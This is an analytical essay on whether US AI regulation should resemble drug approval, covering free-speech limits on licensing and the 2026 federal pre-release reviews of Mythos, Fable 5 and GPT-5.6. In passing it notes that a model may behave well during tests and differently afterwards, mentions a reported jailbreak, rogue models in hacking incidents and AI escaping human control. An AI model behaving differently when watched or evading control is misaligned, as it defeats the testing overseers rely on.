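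Carpenter and Ezell consider measurement perhaps the most serious obstacle. Researchers in a drug trial can count cases of liver damage among thousands of patients. AI testers often rely on red teaming, in which they try to provoke a model into dangerous behaviour, but they can look only for dangers they have thought of. Carpenter and Ezell compare this with the stress tests that regulators ran before the 2008 financial crisis, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. Unlike a drug molecule, a model may also behave well during a test and differently afterwards.

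Carpenter and Ezell worry almost as much about enforcement. American agencies employ more than 60,000 bank examiners, and nothing comparable exists for AI. Even the FDA struggles with enforcement once a drug is on sale. Five years after it approved a group of drugs in 2008, companies had completed only 26 of the 85 follow-up studies they had promised. An unreleased model, unlike a failed drug left on a shelf, can still do harm if someone steals it, so Carpenter and Ezell, like Anderljung and colleagues, consider requiring approval for training as well as for release.

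Chilson and Thierer, by contrast, think that drug approval is harmful even where it works as intended, and that requiring approval for AI would spread the harm through the economy. Carpenter and Ezell expressly take no position on whether drug approval is a good policy. They ask whether a similar system would work for AI, and they think it might one day. The 1906 drug law gave federal officials no veto over new medicines. Review before sale came in the 1930s, and the requirement to prove effectiveness in 1962, as pharmacology and statistics improved. Registration and reporting rules could similarly give AI regulators experience before they take on approval. Carpenter and Ezell admit that the worst harms might arrive before such a gradual process is complete.

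In *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, an early draft, Carpenter (2024) allowed that the libertarian critics "may have it right". One of his conditions for approval regulation also supports their case. Such regulation is easier when an industry has few firms, because a regulator can monitor all of them. An AI licence would therefore work best in the kind of concentrated market that Thierer and Chilson fear it would create.

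Some dangers are easier to measure than others. An article in Just Security argued for mandatory review because officials can test a model's ability to attack computers, and because a threshold for that ability is far less contested than one for bioweapons or self-harm. Mythos is one of these easier cases. A regulator could find out whether a model breaks into test systems without first defining "safe" for everything else the model does, but that would establish much less than Hassett's phrase implied.

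### Licences and free speech

Chilson and Thierer's last objection is constitutional. AI models produce information, so they have some First Amendment protection. A drug-style approval process for models sounds to Chilson and Thierer like an unconstitutional prior restraint, which is a government ban on speech before it occurs.

Mark and Scher (2025) examined this question in detail in *Governing AI R&D*. They want the government to restrict dangerous models, so they have a reason to find licensing lawful, but they set out the opposing arguments and concede several of them. The Supreme Court has never ruled on whether software or a language model's output is speech, so Mark and Scher reason from older cases and reach different answers for different parts of a model.

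The algorithms that engineers write to train and run a model are probably protected. In the 1990s a federal court sided with Daniel Bernstein, an academic who needed an export licence to publish an encryption program, because programmers use source code to explain ideas to one another. The weights, the billions of numbers that a model learns in training, are probably not protected. Engineers don't read them to learn one another's ideas, and Mark and Scher compare them to machine-readable code, to which the appeals court in Bernstein's case did not extend protection. Outputs are probably protected as the user's speech, though not as the model's.

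That last answer supports much of Chilson and Thierer's case. Requiring a licence to release weights in effect decides which tools people may use to write and to learn, even though it may look like a rule about a machine. Mark and Scher accept that courts could well treat it as a prior restraint. They distinguish two kinds. A classic prior restraint forbids publication outright, as when the Nixon administration tried to stop the New York Times from printing the Pentagon Papers, and the government must show that publication would surely cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage. An administrative prior restraint requires speakers to get a permit, and courts allow it if the scheme has clear standards, prompt decisions, a right to go to court and a rule that the government must justify a refusal. Mark and Scher put AI licensing in this second group.

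The standard a court applied would then depend on what officials tested. If they examined only what a model can do, such as break into a computer, a court might call the rule content-neutral, meaning that it does not single out any subject or opinion. The government would then need to show only that the rule serves an important interest, and it might not need the safeguards. If officials refused a licence because a model explains how to make a pathogen, they would be judging content, and the government would have to show that the rule is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, a test that laws rarely pass. Mark and Scher think a bioweapons rule could pass it, because in 2010 the Supreme Court let the government forbid people to train designated terrorist groups, even in peaceful conflict resolution. They are less confident about rules against an AI escaping human control, because a judge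 may find that risk too speculative.

The First Amendment probably does not forbid every AI licence, but it would rule out some designs, possibly including Hassett's. A drug company has to prove its product safe, and the FDA can wait until it does. Under the safeguards that Mark and Scher describe, the government would have to decide promptly and carry the burden of proof. They also expect rulemaking to be a bigger obstacle than free speech, because agencies write rules more slowly than companies build models. Chilson and Thierer have long made a similar argument.

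## Federal review of frontier models before release in 2026

In 2026 the federal government began to restrict frontier models without waiting for Congress to pass a law or for an agency to write public rules. The immediate cause was Mythos, a model that Anthropic held back in April. It could expose weaknesses in the computer systems of banks, governments and hospitals, according to *White House to host meeting on new AI review regime* (2026). Anthropic decided, without needing anyone's permission, to give selected organisations early access instead through a programme called Project Glasswing.

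The Commerce Department already had agreements with leading developers to test their models before release, and in May the White House planned to extend them by executive order. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) describes how the plan collapsed. The White House invited the leaders of five companies to watch Trump sign the order on 21 May, then called off the ceremony about three hours before it was due. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had phoned Trump that morning. Sacks reportedly passed on an industry fear that voluntary review could become de facto licensing, optional on paper but impossible for companies to refuse in practice. Trump told reporters that he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China.

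The May draft would have given officials up to 90 days to review each model. Chilson pointed out that developers had recently released six models in three months. At that rate, if officials took the full 90 days, they would have been reviewing about six models at any time.

### The June order

On 2 June, Trump signed a similar order, Executive Order 14409, which cut the review period to 30 days. Under the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their ability to attack computers. A developer may ask whether its model is covered. If it is, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and may work with officials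 to choose those partners.

The trusted partners get the model before the public does, and the order does not limit how long that stage may last. It also sets no deadline for the NSA to decide whether a model is covered. The wait for public release could therefore exceed 30 days even if every official followed the order.

Section 3(c) of the order disclaims any mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Chilson welcomed the disclaimer. On the day of the signing, Vigliarolo (2026) reported in *Trump's AI E-(I)-O could let feds pick winners and losers* that Chilson considered the order better than the "current informal approach". But he warned that gaps in the order could let officials favour some companies over others, and he hoped Congress would write actual rules. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute called the order a step in the right direction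 but feared that officials could use their discretion against companies in conflict with the administration.

The order also directed the Treasury to form a clearinghouse where government and industry would find software flaws and coordinate repairs. This part of the order relies on voluntary cooperation and gives officials no power to hold back a model. The Gold Eagle programme of July seems to have come from it.

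### Fable and GPT-5.6

On 12 June, ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign access to two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Fable 5 was the public version of Mythos 5 (Brennan Center, 2026). The department cited national security concerns about a reported jailbreak, a way around the safeguards that stop a model from helping with dangerous requests. Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, complained in Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI* that the controls came with "about 90 minutes' notice".

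Anthropic took both models offline for everyone, including Americans, presumably because it could not identify foreign users in the time available. They stayed offline for more than two weeks. Access then returned gradually, starting in the last days of June at the earliest.

On 26 June OpenAI announced that, at the government's request, it would first release GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, and that it had told the government who they were. Altman called this "bad news" and said OpenAI had planned an open launch. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given the company "the green light" for a broad launch.

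These steps had very different legal foundations.

| Date in 2026 | Step | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic restricts Mythos | None needed |
| 2 June | Trump orders a voluntary review | General presidential authority, with no statute named as the source |
| 12 June | Commerce cuts off foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Export controls |
| 26 June | OpenAI limits GPT-5.6 | A government request, which OpenAI accepted |
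| 1 August | Officials complete the review framework | The June order |
| 29 September | AI companies sign a safety accord with Trump | None, though Trump called it "morally binding" |

The administration could not lawfully have made the review compulsory by executive order alone. An article in Just Security argued that courts would quickly stop a permit scheme that had no plausible basis in a statute. Export controls do have a basis in a 2018 law, in which Congress gave the executive broad power over exports and exempted these decisions from the usual procedure for challenging a federal agency in court. A company can still bring a constitutional claim, but that takes time.

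### The secret framework

The administration finished its review framework by the deadline of 1 August. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would begin to use it. Some details came out after officials met technology companies on 4 August. The plan would exempt lower-cost open models, according to Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*.

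By September, groups on both the left and the right were asking the White House to publish the framework. Stan (2026) noted in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the large companies had read it, while the White House had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. The framework was still secret on 13 October, when Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders could not tell which models it covered, who had access to it or whether it prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

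On 29 September Trump signed another voluntary arrangement, an accord with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI. The companies promised to set up internal controls, hire an independent auditor to check them and have a board committee read the results (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The accord leaves open whether these promises should later become law. It does not require anyone to approve a model before release, so on its own it is closer to an audit than to a licence.

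### "Voluntary" review and de facto licensing

When Trump signed the June order, Ball argued that it really created an involuntary licensing regime. After the limits on GPT-5.6, he wrote in FAI's *What Should Be Done* (2026) that events had proved him right. He complained mainly that nobody knew what a company had to do to get its licence. He thought even the administration did not know which safety standards would make it comfortable with the release of a model as capable as Mythos.

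The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reached the same conclusion from the left. It conceded that no single step amounted to licensing, but argued that once Commerce had forced Fable offline, every other developer knew what could happen to a company that displeased the government, so a request to delay a launch became hard to refuse. Adam Conner wrote both this article and the October list of open questions, so the two count as one opinion. Ball has an interest in the matter, since he joined OpenAI at about this time.

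The administration denies that it licenses models. It can point to the disclaimer in the June order, and an official still described the review as voluntary in August.

The GPT-5.6 case supports the critics better than the Fable case does. Officials asked OpenAI to delay the launch, and it opened the model to everyone only after they agreed, as it would have under a licensing rule. Fable was already on sale when Commerce acted, which makes the order more like a product recall, and Thierer and Chilson have always accepted that agencies may take unsafe products off the market. But the maker of a recalled car can normally find out which standard it failed and contest the decision, while Anthropic had an hour and a half to do so.

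Nobody knows what would have happened if OpenAI had refused. The clearest evidence that the review is not de facto licensing would be a company that released a covered model without review and suffered no consequences. Because the list of covered models is secret, outsiders might not recognise such a case.

### Delay, favouritism and spreading control

The delays of 2026 were short. The government approved GPT-5.6 for broad launch 12 days after its limited launch, which is about 3 or 4 percent of the 10 to 15 months that Chilson and Thierer give as a model's life on the market. Ball thinks this understates the cost, because developers depend on the few months after release, before competitors catch up and profit margins shrink (quoted in Willison 2026). If that period lasts three months, 12 days is 13 percent of it. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that such limits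 could also help Chinese companies sell competing models abroad. That is plausible, since foreign customers who lost Fable overnight have a reason to want a supplier outside Washington's control, but two episodes in one month are too few to show a market shift.

Thierer was more worried about favouritism. Three days after Commerce acted against Anthropic, he said the administration's priority had apparently become "taking down Anthropic". He did not want "politically unfavored actors" to have to pull models off the world market late on a Friday afternoon, and he called the vetting plan "not voluntary at all" (R Street Institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026)).

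There were grounds for suspicion. The Defense Department had been fighting Anthropic since February and was trying in court to have it designated a "supply chain risk". Anthropic then received an order with almost no warning, while OpenAI received a request. But there is also an innocent explanation, which is that officials believed users had broken the safeguards on a model that was already public, whereas GPT-5.6 had not been released and could wait. OpenAI also faced restrictions. The known facts fit both explanations, and the evidence that would distinguish them, such as the standard officials applied to each model, is not public.

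The secrecy probably favours large companies, as proponents of the capture argument would expect. A developer that has read the framework can design its tests and launch dates around it rather than guess what it requires. The exemption for lower-cost open models should protect many small developers from this disadvantage, but only if they can find out whether they qualify.

Within four weeks of the June order, the government had restricted the models of two leading developers. The timing seems to support Sacks's fear that control would spread, but the order didn't cause the first restriction. Commerce already had its power over exports and could have used it against Fable if Trump had never signed anything. Frazier and Rozenshtein had warned in May that abandoning the order would leave the government to deal with companies through back channels, on terms that it set case by case. Trump signed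 the order, but the government still dealt with companies this way, and Axios' *AI+ Government* called the result a "shadow AI policy".

Secrecy also makes it impossible to judge the review's benefits. Officials may have found a serious flaw in GPT-5.6 during those 12 days, or nothing at all. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) said the review could fail to meet its own goals if major developers declined to take part, if the definition of a covered model was too narrow, or if 30 days was too short to find the dangers. It also warned that a government store of sensitive details about models would attract attackers.

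### The case for a public law

Defenders of government review, who in 2023 had to argue from what future models might do, can answer that the danger is no longer hypothetical. By the summer of 2026, a developer had judged its own model too dangerous to release, and the Center for American Progress could point to numerous recent hacking incidents involving rogue models. The Center accepted that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. Support for review had also spread to the right. Shortly before the cancelled ceremony in May, Steve Bannon and more than 60 other figures in Trump's movement had urged Trump to make testing mandatory.

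The Center proposed a statute as a remedy. Congress would let the president restrict a model temporarily, but the government would have to disclose what it had done, the company could go to court, and Congress might be able to overrule the decision. Frazier and Rozenshtein made a related argument that rules can be debated and improved if they are written now, but would be hurried and much broader if written after a major AI attack.

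This is a serious problem for opponents of licensing, who fought public proposals partly because officials would have too much discretion, and then got a system with more discretion and fewer ways to contest it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz charged that opponents of earlier AI bills had accepted a weaker safeguard here. The June order partly supports him, because its closing provisions deny anyone an enforceable right against the government. A company that officials had pressured into waiting could not rely on the disclaimer to sue. The charge fits Chilson less well, because he asked for legislation on the day of the signing.

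Thierer and Chilson could reply that a statute would not necessarily replace the informal pressure. Commerce would keep its export powers unless Congress limited them, so a company might still get private calls from officials as well as a public review. A law would reduce discretion only if it also restricted the other ways officials can put pressure on companies.

### Proposals in Congress

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, but it has not become law. Thierer attacked the proposal, consistent with his earlier work. A ban needs even more enforcement than a licence because it has to stop every developer, including those abroad, for as long as it lasts. It also gives developers no way to show that a particular system is safe.

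A group of senators from both parties discussed a more limited bill in September. It would have imposed a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. The commerce secretary could have demanded proof that a developer was taking those steps, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the draft would also let the government block models and would override state AI laws. Rozen (2026) noted in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* that the negotiators planned some role for the federal courts.

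A power to block is weaker than a licence if the developer may release a model unless the government objects, but it becomes a licence if the developer must submit its proof and wait for an answer.

Anthropic had been circulating an alternative, which Politico published in October. Under this proposal, the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Anthropic had an obvious reason to want a judge involved after what happened to Fable. The Next Web reported that safety advocates considered the proposal weaker than the main bill before Congress, and that Anthropic promised to rewrite a passage overriding some state laws.

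Anthropic's version comes closest to Thierer's view of who should carry the burden of proof, but it shares the weakness of his stricter test for precaution. A court might have found the jailbreak of Fable imminent enough, but it would find it harder to say the same of a model that might one day help an amateur make a biological weapon.

The bipartisan talks had stalled by 29 September. In *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, Everett and Gold (2026) thought it unclear whether the senators could introduce a bill before the November elections. In October the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published her own framework for catastrophic AI risks. On the same day a House Democrat proposed making it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers (Law360, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*). Of these proposals, the House one relies most on the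 ex post remedies that Thierer usually prefers.
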